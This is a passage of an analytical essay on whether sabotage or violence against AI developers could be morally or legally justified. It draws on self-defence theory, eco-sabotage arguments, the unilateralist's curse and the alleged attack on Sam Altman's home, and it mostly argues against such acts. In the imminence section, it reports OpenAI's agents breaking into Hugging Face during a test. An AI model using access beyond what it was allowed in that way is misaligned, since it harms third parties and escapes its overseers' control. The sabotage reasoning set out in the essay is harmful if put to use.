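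In the United States, an acquittal also usually ends the case, because the constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence and prosecutors cannot appeal. No higher court then decides whether the defence should have been available. *Hsiung*, *Schoon* and *Ward* became precedents because the defendants lost at trial and appealed. An acquittal would have spared Kaufmyn a week in jail, but neither an acquittal nor her conviction would bind the judge in a later Stop AI case.

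In England, the attorney general can ask the Court of Appeal to rule on a point of law after an acquittal. The person stays acquitted, but the ruling binds later trials. The government did this after a Bristol jury acquitted four people who had helped to topple a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston. In 2022 the court held that protesters who cause significant damage can't normally rely on proportionality. The 2024 ruling on consent also followed an acquittal. Knorr and Crane lost two possible defences partly because of these acquittals.

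## Whether self-defence principles can justify sabotage or force

Whether the person harmed had done anything wrong matters a great deal in self-defence but little in a necessity plea, where a court weighs one harm against another. Someone fighting off a mugger may hurt him because he is the attacker, and owes him no compensation afterwards. If AI developers were attacking the public in a similar sense, other people might be entitled to wreck their equipment, or even to use force against their staff.

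People often say, as a taunt, that anyone who really thought AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports this taunt and adds that people who do worry about extinction have firmly opposed the idea. The taunt leaves out most of the conditions philosophers and lawyers set for calling an act defensive.

### The conditions for defensive force

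Defensive force is force used to stop a wrongful threat to oneself or others. Six conditions come up repeatedly:

1. There is a wrongful threat, so that someone will otherwise suffer a harm they have a right not to suffer.
2. The person harmed is liable, which means that their own conduct has cost them the right not to be harmed in order to stop the threat.
3. The harm is necessary, because no less harmful means would avert the threat.
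4. It is proportionate, so it is not excessive for the harm averted.
5. It has a reasonable prospect of success.
6. The threat is imminent.

Imminence belongs mainly to the law, and writers disagree about whether morality requires it too.

Liability separates self-defence from necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates the difference with a runaway trolley. A bystander who diverts it from five people towards one workman may be choosing the lesser evil, but the workman keeps his right not to be killed. The benefit therefore has to be much larger than the harm, and the workman's family can claim compensation, whereas a would-be murderer whose victim fights back cannot.

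Being liable to harm also differs from deserving it. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that people can deserve to suffer even if their suffering would prevent nothing, but can't be liable to harm that would prevent nothing. Jonathan Quong likewise gives desert no role in defensive harm. An executive who has lied about a dangerous model may deserve punishment, but that gives a stranger no defensive reason to hurt them.

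The traditional version of the necessity condition requires a defender to choose the least harmful of the options most likely to work. McMahan thinks this is too simple. Suppose a woman can kill two murderous attackers, with a 99% chance of saving herself, or can use a method that is certain to work but would kill a bystander. She ought to choose the first option, despite its slightly lower chance of success. On McMahan's view, necessity is a trade-off between the chance of success and the harm done, and harm to innocent people counts for more.

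Proportionality also depends on who suffers. McMahan calls the limit on harm to people who are liable to be harmed "narrow" proportionality, and the limit on harm to everyone else "wide" proportionality. Under the narrow limit, a defender may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens, but may not use a flamethrower to prevent a slap, even if nothing else would prevent it. The wide limit is much stricter, and a defender may harm a bystander only to prevent something far worse.

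### Thomson, McMahan and Quong on liability

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people are liable to defensive force if they will otherwise violate someone's right not to be harmed, even if they are not at fault. In a standard example, the wind blows a man down a well, and he will crush the person at the bottom. Thomson thought that person could permissibly kill him. Her critics reply that, by her reasoning, a falling stone would violate rights too.

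McMahan argues that people are liable to defensive force only if they are morally responsible for a threat, though they need not be blameworthy. A careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control is not to blame, but she chose to drive knowing it carried a small risk. If someone has to be harmed as a result, McMahan thinks it is fairer that she should be. A man who falls towards someone through no choice of his own took no such risk, so on this view he is not liable. Critics object that taking a tiny risk blamelessly seems too little to make the driver lose her right to life.

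On Quong's account, people are liable to defensive harm when they threaten others and treat them as if they lacked rights they have. He thinks careful driving is justified as a general practice, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it, and a careful driver who endangers someone through bad luck is not liable. A homeowner who reasonably mistakes an innocent visitor for an escaped murderer and shoots at him is liable, because she treats him as if he had no right to life.

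| Person who poses the threat | Thomson | McMahan | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer who attacks out of jealousy | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Careful driver whose car goes out of control | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Homeowner who reasonably mistakes a visitor for a murderer | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Man whom the wind blows down a well | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Quong argues that people may sometimes defend themselves against someone who is not liable to be harmed, because they may give their own lives extra weight. An opponent of AI could try to use this permission, since human extinction would kill them too. But an engineer who was not liable could use the same permission to fight back.

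### Sabotage as disarming an attacker

Destroying an attacker's weapon is usually better than injuring the attacker. *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson 2024) extends this principle to sabotage that protects the environment. On Manson's view, if a machine makes possible an activity that wrongfully endangers people's lives, disabling the machine may literally defend those people, as breaking a gunman's rifle would.

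The most explicit version of the argument comes from Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*. In outline, it runs:

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many people.
2. Certain agents, such as large oil companies, culpably and wrongly contribute a great deal to it.
3. Agents who culpably and wrongly harm others become liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate.
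4. Their victims, and people acting for the victims, have a justification for inflicting that harm, though other considerations may outweigh it.
5. Sabotage can be effective and proportionate.
6. Sabotage that meets both conditions is therefore justified, unless something else outweighs the justification.

Arridge focuses on companies because they contribute much more to the harm from pollution than individuals do. They make decisions as companies, and Arridge argues that they knew about the harm for decades and lobbied against the alternatives. Sabotage could stop a polluting machine directly. It could also deter investors, who would have to account for the risk of further attacks.

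Arridge judges whether an option is effective by what the defender knows and how likely it is to succeed, so defenders don't always have to use the gentlest means that would work. For example, if a victim could stop an extremely ticklish attacker with a feather but has no reason to know this, the victim may hit him instead. This standard could allow sabotage where slow, peaceful campaigning might also have worked. Manson is stricter, and ideally wants people to exhaust legal means first and then civil disobedience.

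Manson tests the theory on Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who in 2017 admitted damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction equipment. A campaign group put the damage at about $6 million and the delay at two months. Reznicek was sentenced to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. Manson thinks they have an arguable case but prefers the Valve Turners, five activists who warned the operators before shutting off four pipelines in 2016 and destroyed almost nothing. A Washington court overturned the conviction of one of the five, Ken Ward.

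Both papers answer several objections, including that a saboteur forces a private moral view on a democracy. Manson accepts this objection when other citizens may reasonably reject the view, such as the belief that animals have the same right to life as people. But nobody may reject the human right to life, Manson argues, so a saboteur who protects it appeals to a value that society already holds. This reply is less useful against AI developers, because their defenders also value human life but dispute whether AI development endangers it.

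Critics also call individual acts futile, since no single pipeline causes climate change. Manson answers that an act can be part of a larger strategy. This is reasonable if the strategy exists and other people are carrying it out, but one person's hope that others will follow doesn't make an act effective.

Sabotage could also raise oil prices and hurt the poor. Arridge replies that governments and markets come between the act and its effects, and that the benefit to future generations might outweigh a temporary harm. The first reply is weak, because a saboteur can easily foresee that prices will rise. The second needs evidence that the benefit will follow. Arridge claims only that sabotage can have a justification of this kind, and leaves open whether any particular act is right overall.

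### The argument applied to AI

An argument for defensive action against an AI developer would need these premises:

1. By developing frontier AI, the company wrongfully threatens people with grave harm.
2. Whoever the act would harm is liable to that harm.
3. The harm is imminent, or there is some other good reason not to wait.
4. No lawful or less harmful means would work.
5. The act would probably reduce the danger.
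6. The act would not do excessive harm, either to liable people or to bystanders.

If all six premises are true, the act is permissible. The argument is weaker than its weakest premise because it needs all six to be true. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%.

### Whether development is a wrongful threat

Developers can't claim to be unaware of the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists losing control of AI systems among the technology's serious risks and calls building it too fast "reckless". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

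But acknowledging a risk does not mean agreeing that the work is wrong, and experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. The same post covers many sceptics. The AI version of the argument starts from a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet, whereas Arridge could start from a physical process that scientists have measured for decades.

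This disagreement doesn't make the risk acceptable. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. But people constantly impose small risks on one another, usually without wronging anyone. Quong's treatment of driving suggests asking whether the benefits of AI development justify the practice as developers carry it out. Amodei argues that they can, if companies build carefully, because AI could cure most major diseases and create great wealth. Others think no company is being careful enough. A person who settles this question alone, by relying on the most alarming expert, has not shown that there is a wrongful threat.

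It is easier to show that a particular company has done wrong, such as by publishing the false safety summary in variant A. But correcting a false statement means publishing a true one, and wrecking the company's servers would not do that.

### Who would be liable

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and the fact that each contributes only a little doesn't absolve them. In another standard example, a murderer holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference, but many philosophers think the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

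Unlike these helpers, who know that they are assisting in a murder, most AI engineers believe that they are building something useful. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, describes "minimally responsible" threateners, who include people who have good grounds for believing, mistakenly, that a risky activity won't cause wrongful harm. If AI turns out to be catastrophic, many engineers will fit this description. McMahan's theory might make some of them liable, because they knowingly gambled with other people's lives. They would probably not be liable on Quong's theory if the practice as a whole were justified.

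Executives have more power to change course, and usually know more. An executive who sees the engineer's missing test runs and orders the release anyway treats the public as if it had no right to safety, so all three philosophers would have a reason to hold that executive liable if the model posed a lethal threat. An executive at the same company who delays the release to investigate is in a different position.

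Investors supply money but may know almost nothing about a particular model. Several writers on war doubt that civilians who make small contributions to an unjust war are liable to be killed, and someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund seems no more responsible than those civilians. Users have an even weaker connection to the threat. A student who pays for a chatbot helps to fund its developer, but doesn't join a project to endanger anyone.

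The statement signed by the 1,386 employees makes it harder still to treat a company's staff as a single group. The signers knew about the risk, which counts towards responsibility on McMahan's view, but they also asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. A stranger outside an office can't tell which employees signed, which work on safety and which clean the building. Hereth (2019), in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, argues that when people are uncertain, they should presume that others have kept their rights. Hereth also rejects all liability justifications for harm, but one can accept the presumption without becoming a pacifist.

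### Imminence

Legal writers disagree about why a threat should have to be imminent. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping the requirement, because making a victim wait achieves nothing when force is already the only way to prevent the attack. Suppose a kidnapper says he will kill his prisoner on Friday, then falls asleep on Tuesday beside an unlocked door. If she can reach the door only by hitting him, it would be absurd to tell her to wait until Friday.

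*Defending Imminence* takes the opposite view, that imminence separates aggression, which people may resist, from merely potential threats. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, connects imminence with the state, because private people may use force only when institutions cannot protect them, and a distant threat leaves institutions time to act.

The kidnapper's prisoner is a poor model for someone who fears an AI catastrophe several years away. Her attacker has announced his plan, and nobody else can help her. An AI catastrophe would depend on many decisions that nobody has made yet, such as which models to train, what safeguards to use and whether governments intervene. Even someone who rejects the imminence requirement would therefore have to show that nobody will stop the threat in the meantime. If Christiano's estimate of six to twelve months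 is right, there is much less time, but still enough for a court to consider an emergency order or for a new Congress to meet.

An AI system can also pose an imminent threat, as OpenAI's agents did while they were breaking into Hugging Face. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed the intrusion on its second day, failed to reach any manager, and shut the test down without permission, losing a week of results. This would technically be sabotage, but the engineer would have met all six conditions, since the threat was wrongful and already under way, shutting down the test would have stopped it, and only the company responsible would have borne the loss.

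### Whether gentler means remain

Opponents of frontier AI still had lawful options in early December 2026, and estimates of what would slow AI down suggest that these would be more effective than sabotage. This weakens a possible reply, following Arridge, that lawful means are less effective and that defenders needn't choose them merely because they do less harm.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues.

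Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran this proposal through the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
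| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days, to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days, to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |

The figures aren't exactly comparable because the milestones differ, and they all come from one group's model. The waiting periods also have to apply throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has adopted its 14-day version only as an experiment. Even so, a 60-day waiting period produces about fifty times as much delay as a six-week interruption to one training run. A campaigner who raised the chance of such a rule by two percentage points would gain about two and a half days of delay on average, roughly as much as a saboteur who caused the six-week interruption. An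 attack that made legislators two percentage points less likely to adopt the rule would cancel out its own benefit.

### Why huge stakes do not settle proportionality

The benefit of sabotage depends on how much it changes the chance of a disaster, as the benefit of speaking out does for an engineer. The possibility that everyone on Earth could die is therefore not enough to show that two and a half days are worth a great deal of broken equipment.

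Suppose, generously, that a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, and that every day contributes equally. A delay of two and a half days would reduce the chance by 10 × 2.5 ÷ 365, or about 0.07 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is about 5.5 million lives saved on average.

This apparently overwhelming argument for sabotage depends on a difference too small for anyone to measure. Suppose the attack also raised the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because a backlash discredited people who warn about AI. The overall chance would then rise by about 0.03 points, which would mean about 2.5 million more deaths on average. The enormous stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, so nobody can tell from the stakes alone whether an act would help or hurt.

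The assumption that each day of delay is equally useful is also doubtful. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer. Amodei gave security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) as the reasons for Anthropic's delay. After sabotage, some of the staff who do that work would be repairing equipment and looking for the intruder, so a six-week delay might produce no extra safety research.

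Delay can also cause deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, postponing it by two and a half days would lead to about 42,500 more deaths. On these figures, delay would do more harm than good if a full year of it reduced the chance of extinction by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Many sceptics would expect a smaller reduction. The people who would die waiting for a treatment are not liable to be harmed, so their deaths have to be justified under the stricter, wide form of proportionality.

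A saboteur would also be acting on behalf of billions of people who never asked to be defended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that rescuers judging whether a harm is proportionate must not count the benefit to anyone who validly refuses their help. Some people who want faster AI progress would refuse. Their refusal may not be valid if they have badly misjudged the danger, but a saboteur who argues this is again relying on the disputed forecast.

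Even a large expected benefit doesn't meet the other conditions for self-defence, because it can't make a cleaner liable to harm or show that nothing gentler would work. A defender of sabotage could drop the claim of liability and argue that sabotage is the lesser evil, as people argue when a bystander diverts the trolley. That argument is more plausible for breaking machines than for injuring people. But it still requires that the benefit greatly exceed the harm and that no less harmful method could achieve it, and the comparison with a waiting period suggests that one could.

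### Property and persons

Sabotaging an AI developer's computers is only partly like disarming a gunman. A gunman is using his rifle only for the attack, and breaking it ends the attack. The computers that train a model may also run services for hospitals or small businesses, and people in the building could be hurt. The developer can also move the training run to other computers, in which case the sabotage would not have removed the threat.

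Manson defends sabotage that damages property but, in practice, rules out attacks on people. A harmful project nearly always depends on some object, so disabling that object is nearly always a less harmful alternative to hurting a person. Manson adds that if no argument could distinguish damaging property from attacking people, all eco-sabotage should be impermissible, because otherwise the theory would legitimise murder.

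Attacks on people fail more of the conditions than attacks on property do. Arridge's argument for liability concerns companies. Even if an AI company were liable to lose its servers, a particular employee would not thereby be liable to be injured, just as employees are not liable for the company's debts. An outside attacker seldom knows what that employee did, and may also injure guards, colleagues or relatives. Death is also irreversible, whereas a company can replace a server or be compensated for it.

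Violence against one employee would also be very unlikely to stop the work, because colleagues share their knowledge and rival companies employ people with the same skills. On McMahan's account, nobody can be liable to a harm that would prevent nothing, so an ineffective attack would wrong even the most reckless executive. Some philosophers hold that an attacker may be liable even to unnecessary force, but they generally agree that using such force is wrong.

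If every contributor to frontier AI were liable to be killed, self-defence principles would seem to permit killing thousands of them, one after another. Philosophers have struggled to explain why there should be any limit on the number of liable attackers a defender may kill. Most people would sooner reject the theory than accept killing on that scale, which is a strong reason to doubt that people forfeit their right to life merely by working on a risky technology.

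### The law of self-defence and defence of others

The legal rules are narrower than the moral ones. As usually stated, the law lets people use force that they reasonably believe necessary to protect themselves against what *Self-Defense Without Imminence* calls an "imminent and unlawful attack". Much the same rule applies to people defending someone else.

The Model Penal Code defines unlawful force, roughly, as force used against someone without their consent that amounts to a crime or a civil wrong. Training a model is not force against anyone, and neither is writing a false safety summary, though the summary may be unlawful. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face comes closer to the definition, because it may be a crime and has an identifiable victim. But it is an attack on computers, and under the law their owner should normally respond by shutting the intruder out and calling the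 police.

The Code also requires the defender to be resisting force by a particular person "on the present occasion". The California Supreme Court stressed in *In re Christian S.* (1994) that fear of future harm is not enough, however great the fear and however likely the harm. A defendant therefore can't justify force by pointing to the size of a future AI catastrophe. A plea of defence of others fails too, because the members of the public being defended would not yet have a right to use force themselves.

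The law has ways other than self-defence to deal with dangers that are spread over many people or years. The legal scholar Larry Alexander groups self-defence with restraining orders and preventive detention as measures that restrict or harm people before they do harm. Officials normally control the other measures, and can examine evidence and hear the other side before they act. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes private violence from force by a well-functioning state, which people can predict and therefore avoid. If a law forbade large training runs without a licence, a company would know how to avoid police action, but it could not know how to satisfy everyone who might attack it out of fear of AI.

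Self-defence is mainly a defence to crimes against people, so someone who damaged a developer's equipment would usually have to plead necessity instead. An attack on an engineer would be unlawful force, and the engineer would be entitled to use reasonable force to stop it.

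## Mistaken judgement and backlash when individuals act alone

Someone could honestly believe that an attack on an AI developer would meet every condition for defensive force, and be wrong about one of them. If enough people consider whether such an attack is justified, at least one will probably make that mistake, even if most are careful. The same problem affects leaks and, less seriously, confidential reports.

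### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best, their estimates of the action's value still differ, and whoever has the highest estimate decides for the whole group, because it takes only one person to act. For example, many people could have brought European rabbits to Australia but had not when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

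Model weights raise the same problem. Many employees may have access to them, and nearly all may think publishing them would be dangerous, but one who disagrees could publish them anyway.

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each of n people independently has a probability q of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all hold back is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

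| People able to act | Each wrong 1% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Very small error rates don't help much if the group is large. In a movement of 10,000 people, each with a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that violence is justified, the chance that somebody reaches that conclusion is 63%.

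Bostrom and colleagues derive q from the size of people's errors, treating each person's estimate as the act's true value plus a random error. If the true value is one unit below zero and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, about 16% of people will think the act worthwhile. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one will is about one half. Fewer people misjudge an obviously terrible act, so the curse is worst for acts whose value is hard to estimate. Sabotage meant to delay AI is one of these, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction could turn its expected benefit into a harm.

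The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Members of one movement often read the same forecasts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes it less likely that at least one of them makes a mistake, but more likely that several do at once.

The unilateralist's curse can also affect AI companies. If five companies could each release a dangerous kind of model, the one that most underestimates the danger will release it first. This is a good argument for rules that bind all five, but not for sabotage, because a saboteur would also be deciding alone.

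### Talking, discounting and deferring

The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest of several ways to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but the people concerned may not know one another, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous.

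People can also discount their own estimates of an action's value. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner is usually whoever overvalued the item most. Somebody thinking of acting alone can similarly ask how far they would trust their estimate if everyone else in the same position had considered the matter and decided against acting. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to about 1, which is the size of a typical error.

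Few people can do that calculation about a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to a law, a custom or a majority vote. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people may keep believing the group is wrong as long as they don't act on that belief. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped some kinds of genetic engineering until they could discuss the dangers, and agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February. If a vote isn't possible, each person can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority would approve. With twenty people who are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority would wrongly approve a harmful act less than once in a billion cases, again assuming independent errors.

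It is less clear who should get a vote. The people able to act may be a small and unusual group, while millions of others would have to live with the result. An opponent of AI who polls only fellow activists, or a chief executive who polls only the board, does little to avoid the unilateralist's curse.

### When deference silences a good warning

In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making on Vietnam. Most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own argument. They reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know, and that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the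 failures. They concede that acting alone may have benefited humanity overall, because other pressures made people too obedient.

The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that concession much further. It argues that those pressures still exist, because people who dissent can lose friends, funding and promotion, and that a general rule of deference would add to them. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. It recommends arguing about the specific harm an act might do instead of invoking the curse.

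One reader replied that new technology makes mistakes harder to reverse. Another pointed out that the model assumes everyone wants the common good, but many of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. The second reply seems more useful for thinking about AI companies. The engineer who found the missing test runs has colleagues whose shares may rise if the AI model comes out on time, and some of them may have hidden the runs. Their disapproval of a report to the attorney general is weak evidence that reporting would be a mistake. Disapproval from an outside safety researcher with nothing to lose should count for much more.

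*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that someone who has properly allowed for the unilateralist's curse may still go ahead alone, and objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw that affects any agent.

The same calculation applies when a warning needs unanimous approval. If twenty people must approve a warning before it can leave a company, and each wrongly rejects a good warning 5% of the time, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%. Letting employees go straight to an official, as California's SB 53 does for covered employees, avoids this problem.

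### Reports that somebody else can check

A mistaken confidential report is less likely to cause harm because someone else decides whether to act on it. Suppose that each of twenty employees has a 5% chance of sending the attorney general a mistaken report about the same model, and that the office wrongly acts on one mistaken report in ten. The chance of at least one mistaken report is 64%, but the chance that the office wrongly acts on any of them is only about 10%, if it judges each report separately. If the same employees were each deciding whether to disable the model themselves, nobody would check their judgement, and the chance that at least one of them would wrongly disable it would be 64%.

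An official who pursues a case by mistake can also drop it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse still applies to reversible acts, because people waste effort undoing mistakes and some harm may happen before anyone notices. A colleague who is falsely accused in a report may have a miserable month, but that is much less harmful than publishing the colleague's name or destroying the company's equipment.

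### Why people who fear extinction oppose violence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for over two decades, thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody attacked Sam Altman's home. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would confine the specialised chips used for large AI models to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He accepts that states might have to enforce it militarily if diplomacy failed. But he opposes attacks by individuals, partly because people can't predict and avoid them the way they can with lawful force.

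Yudkowsky's main argument is that individual violence would not work. If one company closed, its researchers would go to others, and somebody else would buy the chips it had planned to use. If one executive left, the company would appoint another. A ban in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to build the same system, which would endanger people in the first country just as much. Yudkowsky contrasts this with climate change, where closing one coal plant makes the world slightly less warm. He thinks stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people who would otherwise die.

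His claim about delay is probably too strong, since safety researchers or diplomats could use extra time. But an attack would probably gain very little time, and it could make a treaty harder to reach.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, another blog post, lists eighteen reasons to expect violence to backfire. Politicians would refuse to meet anyone connected with the movement. China's government, whose cooperation a treaty would need, would probably stop dealing with it. Companies could cite security to justify cancelling outside audits and keeping research secret, and might treat employees who raise concerns as possible attackers. Governments could move decisions about AI from public hearings to defence agencies. If a few of these predictions are right, an attack would make it harder for other people to restrain AI developers by lawful means.

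The post gives little evidence of how likely each effect is. One reader objected that a violent group could form separately from the peaceful ones, and thought that radical environmentalists had done little harm to ordinary climate campaigners. Another pointed out that supporters of violence would not argue their side in public, so the list might contain uncorrected errors. The writer accepted this and admitted to leaving out the best opposing case for fear that someone would quote it out of context.

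### Whether the belief implies violence

The taunt that people who really feared extinction would be bombing AI companies has a more serious argument behind it. Almost everyone accepts that preventing a massacre can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, so critics argue that people who say they fear extinction but reject violence must be insincere. Critics who make a milder version of the argument accept that these people are sincere but hold them responsible when a disturbed listener takes their warnings literally.

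Yudkowsky answers that desperation doesn't make an act effective. A parent who is certain that a child has terminal cancer still has no reason to do something terrible that won't cure the child. He also compares AI with nuclear weapons. People in 1945 could believe that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in war and still not attack the owners of uranium mines, because attacks would not have stopped the spread. They worked on international controls instead. On the milder charge, he thinks leaders should ask their followers to remain peaceful, but that society can't stop discussing a serious danger just because someone might react violently. He adds that the possibility of misuse doesn't make a belief false.

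Replies to Yudkowsky's essay raised several good objections. Some readers were unsettled by the argument that violence is wrong because it fails, since this suggests that it would be fine if it worked. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he does not hold that view. The conditions for defensive force give these readers a better answer, because the people harmed would usually not be liable to the harm, whatever it achieved. Others thought he had shown only that violence does less than peaceful work, not that it does nothing. For most purposes the weaker claim is enough, since force is unnecessary if something gentler would work better.

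Another objection was that legal force isn't always predictable and private force isn't always chaotic. One reader raised the hardest objection to answer, asking what people should do if the companies are rich enough to stop any law from passing. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the failure of one method does not make another work, though someone who accepts this may still have no method that works.

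### A disappearance and an attack

In November 2025 Stop AI, the group that had blockaded OpenAI's offices, warned the police about one of its own members. According to the group's public statement, he had assaulted another member in a dispute over money and had renounced nonviolence, and the other member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. WIRED reported that OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat. An AI researcher who campaigns against the companies had also phoned their security teams to warn them. The man disappeared, and no attack followed. The allegations against him remain unproven. The people who reported him could not wait for proof, but reporting him left room for error because the people they told could investigate.

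The attack on Altman's home on 10 April 2026 injured nobody. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw an incendiary device that set fire to a gate. It alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside, and that police arrested him there. He was allegedly carrying a document that discussed human extinction and encouraged others to commit crimes. The authorities say he had travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

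Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* lists eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and reports that a judge ordered him held until trial. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten, according to Courthouse News. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the firearm charge does not mean he was carrying a gun.

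The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June, police were investigating whether he had help and trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

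ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at the 8 July hearing, the latest with published details, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis. Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not seeking it for now. Psychosis might excuse a defendant, or cast doubt on whether he intended to kill, but it would not justify the act.

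Campaigners who want to stop AI development condemned the attack. Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's leaders were again begging their supporters not to be violent, "but louder now". He also accused some people who favor faster AI development of taunting opponents into violence because violence would help their own side. Pause AI already rejected all lawbreaking, and Stop AI's nonviolence policy covers property as well as people. Even so, critics soon blamed people who warn about extinction for what one man had allegedly done.

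### What studies of protest have found

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent movements. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least a thousand participants, that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think much of the difference comes from size, because people who would never join an armed group will join a march or a strike. The average nonviolent campaign had about 150,000 more members than the average violent one. Large movements are also more likely to persuade soldiers and officials to change sides.

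Movements choose their methods, so comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns isn't a fair test of those methods. People may turn to violence where governments have made peaceful protest impossible, in which case violent campaigns would fail more often even if their methods were just as good. Many of the campaigns counted as nonviolent also included some rioting. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) studied 103 non-democratic countries and found that riots were associated with moves towards political freedom. Both kinds of campaign have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

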